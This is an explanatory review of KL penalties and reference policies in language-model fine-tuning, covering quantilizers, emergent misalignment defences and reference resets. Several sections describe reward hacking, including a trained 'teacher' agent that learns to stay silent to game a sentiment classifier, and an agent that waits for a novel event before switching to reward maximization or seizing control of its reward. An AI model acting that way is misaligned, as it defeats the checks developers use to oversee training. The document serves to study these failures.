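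In practice, references that disagree also make training unstable. Le and colleagues start the policy from one reference and clip the other references' log-probabilities to keep them near that reference's. They also give more weight to references that separate the two responses of a pair more sharply. With Llama 2 and Mistral as the two references, accuracy on the hardest of three small preference datasets rose from 54.8% under DPO to 61.3%, and from 52.2% to 56.0% with the models' roles swapped. However, they computed accuracy from the learned reward, and for Tulu 2, accuracy computed this way was 31 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own ranking. Each method's learned reward also uses that method's own anchor, so the percentages are not directly comparable. On standard benchmarks of the models' answers, which avoid both problems, the average gain over DPO was 1.2%.

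## Whether the reference policy can be trusted

Developers also use the KL penalty for safety. A reward rarely covers everything a developer cares about, so a model that pursues it hard may find harmful ways to score well. The safety argument is that the anchor rarely does harm and the penalty keeps the trained model close to the anchor, so the trained model rarely does harm either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this argument in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* and dispute its first premise. The inference also has a weakness even when both premises are true.

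### How much harm a budget allows

If the anchor never does some harmful thing, the argument works perfectly, because a model that did it even occasionally would be infinitely far from the anchor. Suppose instead that the anchor does it with a small probability p, and that the developer limits the divergence over a whole response to B nats. Sorting responses into harmful and harmless ones cannot raise the divergence, so the trained model's probability of harm, q, must satisfy

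$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le B$$

The table gives the largest q that each budget allows.

| Anchor's rate of harm | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9.5% | 41% | 76% | 100% |
| One in a trillion | 4.3% | 20% | 39% | 74% |

The inequality implies a simpler limit, which is close to exact in the 5-nat column:

$$q \le \frac{B + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

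The limit that a KL budget places on how often the trained model shows a harmful behavior depends only on the logarithm of the anchor's rate, so an anchor that is a million times safer makes that limit only about twice as strict. If the anchor shows a behavior one time in a million, a developer who wants to keep the trained model's rate below one in a thousand would have to keep the budget to about 0.006 nats. That leaves little room for useful training, since raising a refusal rate from 50% to 90% takes 0.37 nats.

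These are worst cases, in which the model uses its whole budget on the harmful behavior. It will do so only if that behavior earns more reward than the alternatives, but the difference can be small. At the optimum of the penalized objective, a one-in-a-million behavior reaches 41% if it earns 13.5β more reward, which is 1.35 units when β is 0.1. In practice, the better protection may be that training seldom samples such a rare behavior, but this protection weakens as models get better at searching for high reward.

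### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a much stronger guarantee. It starts from a base distribution over actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

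If we keep only a fraction q of the distribution and rescale it, each action's probability grows by at most a factor of 1/q. Expected cost is a sum of probabilities times costs, so it also grows by at most a factor of 1/q, whatever the costs are. The bound therefore holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful.

A quantilizer is never more than ln(1/q) nats from its base distribution, so one with q = 0.0067 stays within the 5-nat budget. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 0.015%, whereas an arbitrary policy at that distance can raise it to 41%. This is because a quantilizer limits the probability ratio for each output, while KL divergence limits only the average log-ratio, which can stay modest even when a few outputs become vastly more likely.

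The limit applies to good behavior too. The narrow anchor in the earlier three-response example gave the best response 1% of the time, so a 0.1-quantilizer would give it at most 10% of the time, while the KL-penalized policy with β at 0.25 gave it 64% of the time. The limit also weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times more likely. A language model chooses one token at a time, so it would have to quantilize whole responses to keep the original limit.

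Taylor's bound also treats everything missing from the utility function as a harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if the missing part can also be a large benefit. People's ordinary actions might do great harm and great good that roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer could select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones that offset them.

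Carey tested quantilizers in three simple environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the agent was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations outperformed the reinforcement learner in all three environments. They clearly outperformed plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain the poor result.

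### An anchor that imitates a trusted person

Even a strict limit on how far a model can move from its reference policy is only as good as that policy. A base model predicts what people would write, and Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when a developer treats that prediction as if it were a trusted person.

Training a model to imitate a person makes the person's divergence from the model small. Safety requires the trained policy's divergence from the person to be small, which imitation does not guarantee. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it with probability 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is then only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

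Leaving that 1% is reasonable, because the imitator has no record of what the person does in a new situation. A careful predictor therefore gives some probability to many possible actions. Cohen and colleagues show that, for an ideal predictor, these include single-minded pursuit of reward. Their predictor is Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of all computer programs. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler programs start with more weight, and programs that predict the data well gain weight.

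Let ξ be this predictor after it has observed the trusted person, U the utility function that the agent maximizes, and E an event that occurs now for the first time. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and h for the history so far. For any target value v below the best achievable utility, the theorem says that some policy π exceeds v while satisfying

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \big[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))\big] \ln 2$$

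Here d is a constant, and the last K measures how hard it is to compute an input that the search for a good policy needs. (The bound printed in the paper is about twice as loose, but this one follows from the proof.)

Adding the instruction "once E happens, start maximizing U" to any program in the mixture makes the program longer by the length of the instruction, Δ bits. The new program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot favor either one. When E occurs, at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's weight is on programs that predict the person will begin maximizing U. An agent that does exactly that has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ ln 2 nats over the rest of its life.

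More training data barely helps, because observing the person for longer affects the bound only by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also wait for such an event, imitating the reference policy until then so that it keeps all of its allowed divergence.

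The theorem is worrying if near-maximal utility is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward. How worrying depends on Δ, and the paper gives no figure for it. If Δ is 20 bits, the switch would require at most 14 nats. If it is 300 bits, the bound would be 208 nats. A tight lifetime limit could rule that out, but an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much in about 21,000 tokens. Real language models are also far from Solomonoff induction.

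KL divergence is still a better choice than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues show that if a developer instead limits total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed utility, even when the anchor is the trusted person.

### The silent teacher

To look for the same weakness in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy for the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token transcript. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The researchers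 therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole transcript, either 10 or 20 nats depending on the run.

The teacher agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and many empty turns fit into one transcript. Most of the divergence from the reference policy came in the first few turns. After several blank lines, the reference policy predicts more blank lines, so continued silence adds almost no divergence. With 20 nats of divergence allowed, the agent could also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

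When the researchers doubled the transcript's length but kept the total budget the same, the divergence per token fell. However, the teacher's turns were empty about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token. The budget table supports this, since a small allowance per token can add up to a large total over a long response.

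Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent was further from the people who wrote the training data than from the anchor. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens once in 22,026 times into something that always happens, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. But this is a guess. Web text contains badly copied transcripts with blank turns, and if these are common enough, the anchor may have learned its data correctly. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can divert a language model into a simple, unhelpful pattern with only a small KL divergence. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general.

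### A pessimistic anchor

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor that keeps a set of the leading hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would take an average instead. If one hypothesis in the set gives an action probability zero, the anchor does too, and no finite budget permits that action.

As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the anchor never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the anchor is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy that stays within a divergence budget measured from the anchor also stays within that budget measured from the person. If the threshold for entering the set is low enough, the true description stays in it forever with high probability.

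The minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. If one hypothesis predicts two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.6 and 0.4, the anchor assigns 0.6 and 0.1. An imitator built this way asks the person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in earlier work that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite over all time, so requests become rarer, but they need not stop. A probability that falls as t^(−0.4) meets this condition and would still mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

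Nobody knows how to compute such an anchor for a language model, and it would fix only part of the problem. The budget table applies even to a perfect copy of the person, so an act that the person commits one time in a million could still rise to a probability of 41% with a budget of 5 nats. The budget rules out only acts that the person would never commit.

### Anchors learned from demonstrations

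In robotics, reference policies often have the opposite problem and are too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied neural-network reference policies learned from expert demonstrations in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. In each state, such a policy predicts a mean and a variance for the action. Away from the demonstrated states, the mean is often poor, so the variance should be large, but they found that it collapsed towards zero.

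For two normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where μ is the trained policy's mean action, and μ₀ and σ₀² are the anchor's mean and variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The penalty therefore pulls the policy hardest towards the anchor where the anchor knows least.

Rudner and colleagues tested whether the variance alone was the problem by training a simulated hand to open a door, using anchors with identical means and different variances. Following the shared mean without further training opened the door about 80% of the time. Policies trained with variances from neural networks never succeeded more than 20% of the time. With the variance from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, the success rate was nearly 100%.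 So an anchor with a badly calibrated variance can make the trained policy perform much worse than the anchor's mean does on its own.

Neither setting a minimum variance nor using ensembles of several networks solved the problem. The failure of ensembles is a bad sign for the pessimistic anchor, because Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble as a possible way to approximate the set of hypotheses, though they are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. A language model's anchor has no such variance parameter, but the result shows that a model which imitates well on its training data may give meaningless probabilities outside that data.

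### Emergent misalignment and a trusted anchor

When a developer fine-tunes an existing assistant, the anchor can be the assistant itself, whose behavior the developer has already tested. The penalty has been tested in this setting on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model harmful in other areas too. Betley and colleagues found this effect with insecure code. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models would like to prevent this effect without blocking legitimate training.

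Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets of 6,000 examples, one containing insecure code and the others subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They held out a tenth of each dataset.

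The first defence added a penalty to the training loss, equal to 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model. The second, LDIFS, penalized the distance between the original model's activations and those of the model being trained. The third added an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training would push the weights less toward producing it. The fourth, inoculation prompting, told the model during training that it was an evil, malicious assistant. The last mixed in ordinary harmless examples, equal to 5% of the data. Its best version, Interleaving++, left out refusals and used examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did.

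They then asked the models 24 general questions, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. They also measured how often the models gave harmful answers in the fine-tuning domain. A high rate is desirable here because it means the defence did not stop the model from learning its narrow task. The table averages the 7B results over the four datasets.

| Training | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
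|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the emergent misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but it also halved how much the model learned of its task. A penalty that applies equally to every change cannot separate harmful generalization from learning the task. Weakening it to 0.03 restored most of the learning, but harmful answers to general questions rose to 10.7%. Strengthening it to 0.3 nearly eliminated both the learning and the harmful answers. For insecure code, however, a penalty of 0.03 cut harmful answers to general questions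 from 4.0% to 0.5% and left learning of the narrow task almost intact.

On harmless tasks, how much the KL penalty hurt learning depended on how unusual the task was for the original model. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the swapped versions, while the model trained with the penalty scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The original model gives the right answers almost no probability, and the penalty kept that probability low. Yet the penalty did no damage on questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer (44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% without it). When a smaller model was trained on school math with reinforcement learning, the penalty lowered its score slightly, from 90.7% to 87.7%.

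Kaczér and colleagues judge Interleaving++ the best defence overall, because it prevented most of the general harm without interfering with the narrow or harmless tasks. The "evil" direction prevented slightly more general harm but ruined the reinforcement learning on math. The ranking is less clear on the 32B model, where general harm averaged 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with Interleaving++. The Interleaving++ figure fell to 0.3% only when the added examples equaled half the data. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

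Even a trustworthy reference policy protects the model only while the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty brought back the broad misalignment.

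## Reference policies that are updated during training

If the reference policy is fixed, the penalty grows as the model improves on it and can hold back further improvement. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can run for thousands of steps, which gives the penalty more time to grow. Many developers therefore replace the reference policy during training. This lets the model continue to change, but the penalty no longer keeps it close to the model the developer started with.

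### Two anchors in one objective

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its reasoning models, as DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*. It used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. A response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

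This objective uses two reference points, the old policy, π_old, and the reference policy, π_ref. The old policy is the version of the model that generated the latest batch of responses. Once a good response is 1 + ε times as likely as it was under π_old, the first term stops growing, which removes the incentive to make the response more likely. This limits how far the model moves on one batch, but not its total movement, because each new batch resets π_old to the current model. With ε at 0.2, an output with probability 0.10 can reach 0.12 before the clipping takes effect, but over ten batches it can reach 0.62. Only π_ref can keep the model near a version older than π_old.

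DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model for 10,400 steps, replacing the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. The old policy changed every 16 steps, because each batch of 8,192 responses supplied 16 training steps.

### What repeated resets add up to

Suppose a developer solves the penalized objective exactly, makes the result the new reference policy, and repeats this with the same reward and the same β. By the closed-form optimum, each round multiplies the probability of every response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. After k rounds,

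$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/k)}$$

This is also the optimum of a single round from the original anchor with a penalty of β/k. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity as the ideal case of a theory of resets. The table follows the narrow anchor from the earlier three-response example, with β = 1.

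| Rounds completed | Poor (reward 0) | Fair (reward 1) | Best (reward 2) | Nats from the previous round | Nats from the original anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.552 | 0.382 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.342 | 0.643 | 0.15 | 2.68 |

With a fixed anchor, the model would stay at the result of the first round however long it trained. With resets, after four rounds it reaches the same distribution as a fixed anchor with β at 0.25. The four steps add up to 0.66 nats, a quarter of the direct distance from the starting point to the final model. If the rounds continue, the probability of the best response approaches 1, and the original anchor's only remaining effect is that responses it gave zero probability stay at zero. Readers therefore need both β and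 the number of resets to tell how tightly a run holds a model to its starting point.

The same thing happens to behavior that the developer wanted to keep. The table breaks down the earlier example, in which the refusal rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in eight equal steps.

| Refusal rate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nats from the previous step | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
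| Nats from the start | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.76 |

Smaller steps would total even less than the 0.22 nats of these eight. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a step a tenth as long adds about a hundredth as much divergence. Eighty steps of 0.01 add up to 0.022 nats. If the anchor follows the model closely enough, the total penalty is almost zero, wherever the model ends up.

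A slight bias in the reward is enough to cause such a decline. When the refusal rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the odds of refusing fall by a factor of 81. With a fixed anchor, the reward for complying would have to exceed the reward for refusing by β ln 81, or 4.39β. With eight rounds, each solved exactly and the reference updated between them, a difference of 0.55β is enough. Under a fixed anchor, a bias of that size would lower the refusal rate only from 0.90 to 0.84, however long training continued.

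### Hard resets in practice

A hard reset copies the current model into the reference policy all at once. DeepSeek reset the reference policy because a model trained for thousands of steps can end up far from its first one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes periodic updates as a way to balance exploration with stable training. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but without a matching run that kept the reference policy fixed, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the resets.

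These resets probably had a negligible effect on the optimum. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, and a correct answer to a math problem earned a reward of 1. Applied directly to these values, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e^1000 in the first round alone. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exact figure, but with a penalty this weak, the original reference policy has almost no effect on the optimum. If the resets helped, they did so by changing the path the model took during training.

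Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) gave a more specific reason in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β set to 0.0001. They found that the KL term could dominate the loss as training progressed, which shrank the model's updates. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, rather than on a schedule, they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

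The training took eight consecutive runs. When the team extended the first run without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, the second run used the same settings and validation scores kept improving. This is the paper's cleanest comparison, but the reset changed both the anchor and the optimizer, so either could have caused the improvement. Several later resets coincided with other changes, such as new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to end, or twice as many responses per question.

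Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) applied reference resets to DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to text unlike anything in the training data. They suspect that this is hard to reverse because a pair's weight in the loss shrinks as the policy comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. Copying the policy into the reference restores the weight to its starting value of one half. In 100 runs of a toy problem, ordinary DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while DPO with an updated reference lowered it.

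They then trained Llama 3 8B from its base model, resetting the reference every 32 steps. Length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.7% with resets. For two related methods, the score rose from 14.4% to 28.1% with IPO, but only from 14.2% to 16.5% with KTO. The fixed-reference scores came from an earlier paper whose set-up they had copied, so differences in training may account for part of the gains. The comparisons on Pythia models were closer. With resets every 512 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won 39.8% of dialogue comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 36.8%, and it won 47.4% of summary comparisons and lost 42.0%.

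By the k-round equivalence, a developer could get the same result by lowering β and keeping the reference fixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this by training the 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β, with and without updates to the reference. They plotted GPT-4's ratings of the answers against KL divergence from the original SFT model. At small divergences, models trained either way scored about the same. At larger ones, ordinary DPO got worse sooner, and the models with an updated reference scored higher at the same divergence. The equivalence assumes that training solves every round exactly, which real training does not do, so how a model reaches a given divergence can affect its quality as much as the size of the divergence.

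### Moving averages

A developer can also update the anchor a little at a time, by averaging its weights with the model's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

The anchor is fixed when η is 1 and is the latest model when η is 0. The values in use vary widely. In their main experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the anchor at every step with η between 0.2 and 0.4, so its weights were on average less than one step old. The model and the anchor are then nearly identical, so every pair keeps a weight of about one half and the anchor can hardly restrain the model. This method still did about as well as hard resets, scoring 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.

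*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends an η of 0.99 with an update every ten steps. The starting model still makes up 37% of that anchor after 1,000 steps, and the weights in the anchor are eventually about 1,000 steps old on average.

Zhang and Ba also worked out how such an anchor changes training. Close to the anchor, KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the weights, so the penalty pulls the model back in proportion to the gap between them. Take one direction in weight space. Let u be the movement per step that the reward alone would cause, and κ the fraction of the gap that the penalty closes at each step. If both stay constant, their equations imply that

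$$\text{gap} \to \frac{u}{1-\eta+\kappa}, \qquad \text{speed} \to u\,\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\kappa}$$

With a fixed anchor, the model slows to a stop at a distance of u/κ. With a moving-average anchor, κ at 0.01 and η at 0.99, the model keeps moving indefinitely at half its unpenalized speed, and the anchor trails it by the equivalent of 50 unpenalized steps. The moving average therefore limits how fast the model moves but not how far it can go. If κ exceeds 1 + η, the gap between the model and its anchor grows without limit and training becomes unstable.

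Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2% with GRPO and a fixed anchor, and 34.8% with a moving-average anchor. Also computing the KL term more precisely raised it to 42.3%. On six mathematics benchmarks, a different model improved from 50.3% to 52.8%. Zhang and Ba credit this gain to the moving-average anchor in one place and to both techniques in another.

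In one comparison, how the penalty entered the training signal mattered more than the choice of anchor. WARP, an earlier method, also uses a moving average, but it penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. On the search tasks it reached 10.6%, far below GRPO with a fixed anchor. Zhang and Ba penalize each token only for its own divergence, which they argue suits long reasoning with reliable rewards.

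### Training without a penalty

Some developers set β to zero. The old policy is then the only remaining reference, and it limits how far the model moves in each batch, but not in total. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues list other recipes that omit it, including the Olmo team's. Liu, Diao and colleagues report the usual argument that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so penalizing that distance hinders learning.

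They reply that this mostly applies to base models. Their own model could already reason coherently before reinforcement learning, so its starting point was more worth keeping. Without a penalty, its output distribution narrowed sharply early in training, and it stopped producing varied answers. A small KL penalty and DAPO's looser upper limit on clipping each reduced this narrowing, and the team used both. Zhang and Ba also needed some penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

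In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and no penalty. Its score on AIME 2024 peaked after about 140 steps and then declined, although its reward on the training problems kept rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference policy. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1.0, it prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving.

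All these studies measured accuracy and stability, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. They offer little evidence on whether a model trained without a penalty keeps its earlier safety training.

### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues give the strongest theoretical case for resets. They start from a quantity called coverage, which measures how often a model π finds the best response:

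$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

Coverage is the average number of samples needed to see one best response, so lower is better. It is 100 for the narrow anchor above and 3.3 for the broad one. If the base model's coverage is 6, a developer who samples a few dozen responses and keeps the one with the highest reward will almost always get a best response. Ideally, reinforcement learning from the same model would also need few samples.

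The probability of the best response can fall even as the average reward rises. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, changes each response's score in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best response has probability 0.2 and reward 1, a good response has probability 0.6 and reward 0.9, and the remaining 0.2 is spread thinly over a very large number of responses with reward 0. The average reward is 0.74. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the good response's score by 0.096 and the best response's by only 0.052, because the model is three times as likely to produce the good one. The average reward rises to 0.752, but the probability of the best response falls to 0.197.

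In this small example the best response recovers before long. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that it can nearly vanish first. For any tolerated shortfall ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model whose coverage is at most 6. They then run REINFORCE with exact gradients, any learning rate α up to 1/5, and any strength of KL penalty towards the base model, including none. If the policy is within ε of the best possible reward from step T onward, then at some earlier step t

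$$C_{\pi_t} = e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T = \Omega\!\left(\frac{C_{\pi_t}}{\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

Here Θ means "of the order of" and Ω means "at least of the order of". Cutting the tolerated shortfall to a quarter doubles the exponent. As the model becomes exponentially unlikely to give the best response, the training signal for that response shrinks too, so recovery takes exponentially many steps.

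A penalty towards the base model fails to prevent this for two reasons. First, β has to shrink in proportion to ε for the policy to come within ε of the best reward. Second, reverse KL increases very little when the policy drops a response. If the base model gives the best response one time in six, and the trained model never gives it but is otherwise unchanged, the reverse KL is ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. The forward KL, which averages over the base model's responses, would be infinite. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of this asymmetry in their Qwen model. Raising β reduced the reverse KL drastically and the forward KL much less, so the model still gave responses that its anchor might give, but it dropped many of them.

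Resets let the developer keep the penalty strong by holding β constant instead of shrinking it with ε. If each round is solved exactly, the best response becomes more likely every time, because no other response's probability is multiplied by a larger factor. After k rounds, the shortfall in reward is at most β ln(C_base)/k. With a base coverage of 6 and β at 1, it falls below 0.1 within 18 rounds. A fixed anchor with β at 1/18 has the same optimum, but REINFORCE may take exponentially long to reach it. The argument for resets is therefore about how training reaches the optimum, which fits what Gorbatovski and colleagues found with DPO.

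The theory also allows small errors in each round, but the tolerance is tight. For a base coverage of 6 and a shortfall of 0.1, the theorem requires 25 rounds, each ending within about a millionth of a nat of its exact optimum. Every intermediate policy then gives the best response at least half as often as the base model did, on most prompts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, and advise solving each round more thoroughly.

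The full guarantees assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of frozen features, and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. They also treat each response as a single unit, with no interaction with an environment. The collapse theorem concerns a problem constructed to produce collapse, so it proves that collapse can happen but not that it is common in language models. The "best" response is whichever one gets the highest reward, so if the reward has a flaw, resets help the model reach the response that best exploits it just as efficiently.

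### Reset intervals and starting anchors

Huang, Wu and colleagues varied the anchor in experiments with ARMOR, their own training method. ARMOR's anchor supplies one correct answer for each training problem instead of acting through a KL penalty. This answer is added to those from the current model, and the training objective treats the model and the anchor as a mixture. The anchor's correct answers therefore stay in the training data even if the model has stopped producing them. Training with ARMOR from the best DAPO checkpoint raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three sets of competition problems from 40.6% to 45.8%.

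One study compared a fixed anchor with anchors replaced every 80, 120 or 160 steps. All four versions beat plain DAPO on AIME 2024, and the three with resets peaked higher than the one without. The fixed anchor therefore limited the model's performance, and resetting the anchor at all mattered more than the exact interval. The evidence comes from a single model, and the researchers selected checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which biases the peak scores upward.

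The starting checkpoint made a clear difference. The method improved the model from both the best checkpoint, at step 140, and a degraded one, at step 200, but performance ended markedly higher from the better one. Both runs used resets every 160 steps. The starting checkpoint was both the first anchor and the model being trained, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a poor anchor from that of a poor starting point. Performance deteriorated rapidly when an ordinary KL penalty was anchored to the original base model instead, so an anchor can evidently be too old as well as too damaged.

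### Errors that pass from one anchor to the next

Resetting the reference policy to the current model assumes that the current model is good enough to constrain later training. If the model has picked up a fault since the previous reset, the penalty no longer discourages that fault and instead discourages changes that would remove it.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) studied this in iterative DPO, where each round's model becomes the reference for the next. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on conversations in which one response was more helpful than the other. After each round, the model wrote new responses, a reward model ranked them, and Fu and Xue swapped a fixed share of the labels at random. In a second version, the reference was a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far, with weights learned from preference data. The table gives each model's win rate against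 the original SFT model.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2, latest model as anchor | Round 3, latest model as anchor | Round 2, merged anchor | Round 3, merged anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

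With clean labels, using the latest model as the anchor kept helping through round 3. With 10% of labels swapped, the third round undid part of the gain, and the decline was larger on prompts from another dataset (from 57.4% to 51.1%). With 70% swapped, most labels were wrong and every round made the model worse, as the k-round formula would predict for a reward with the wrong sign.

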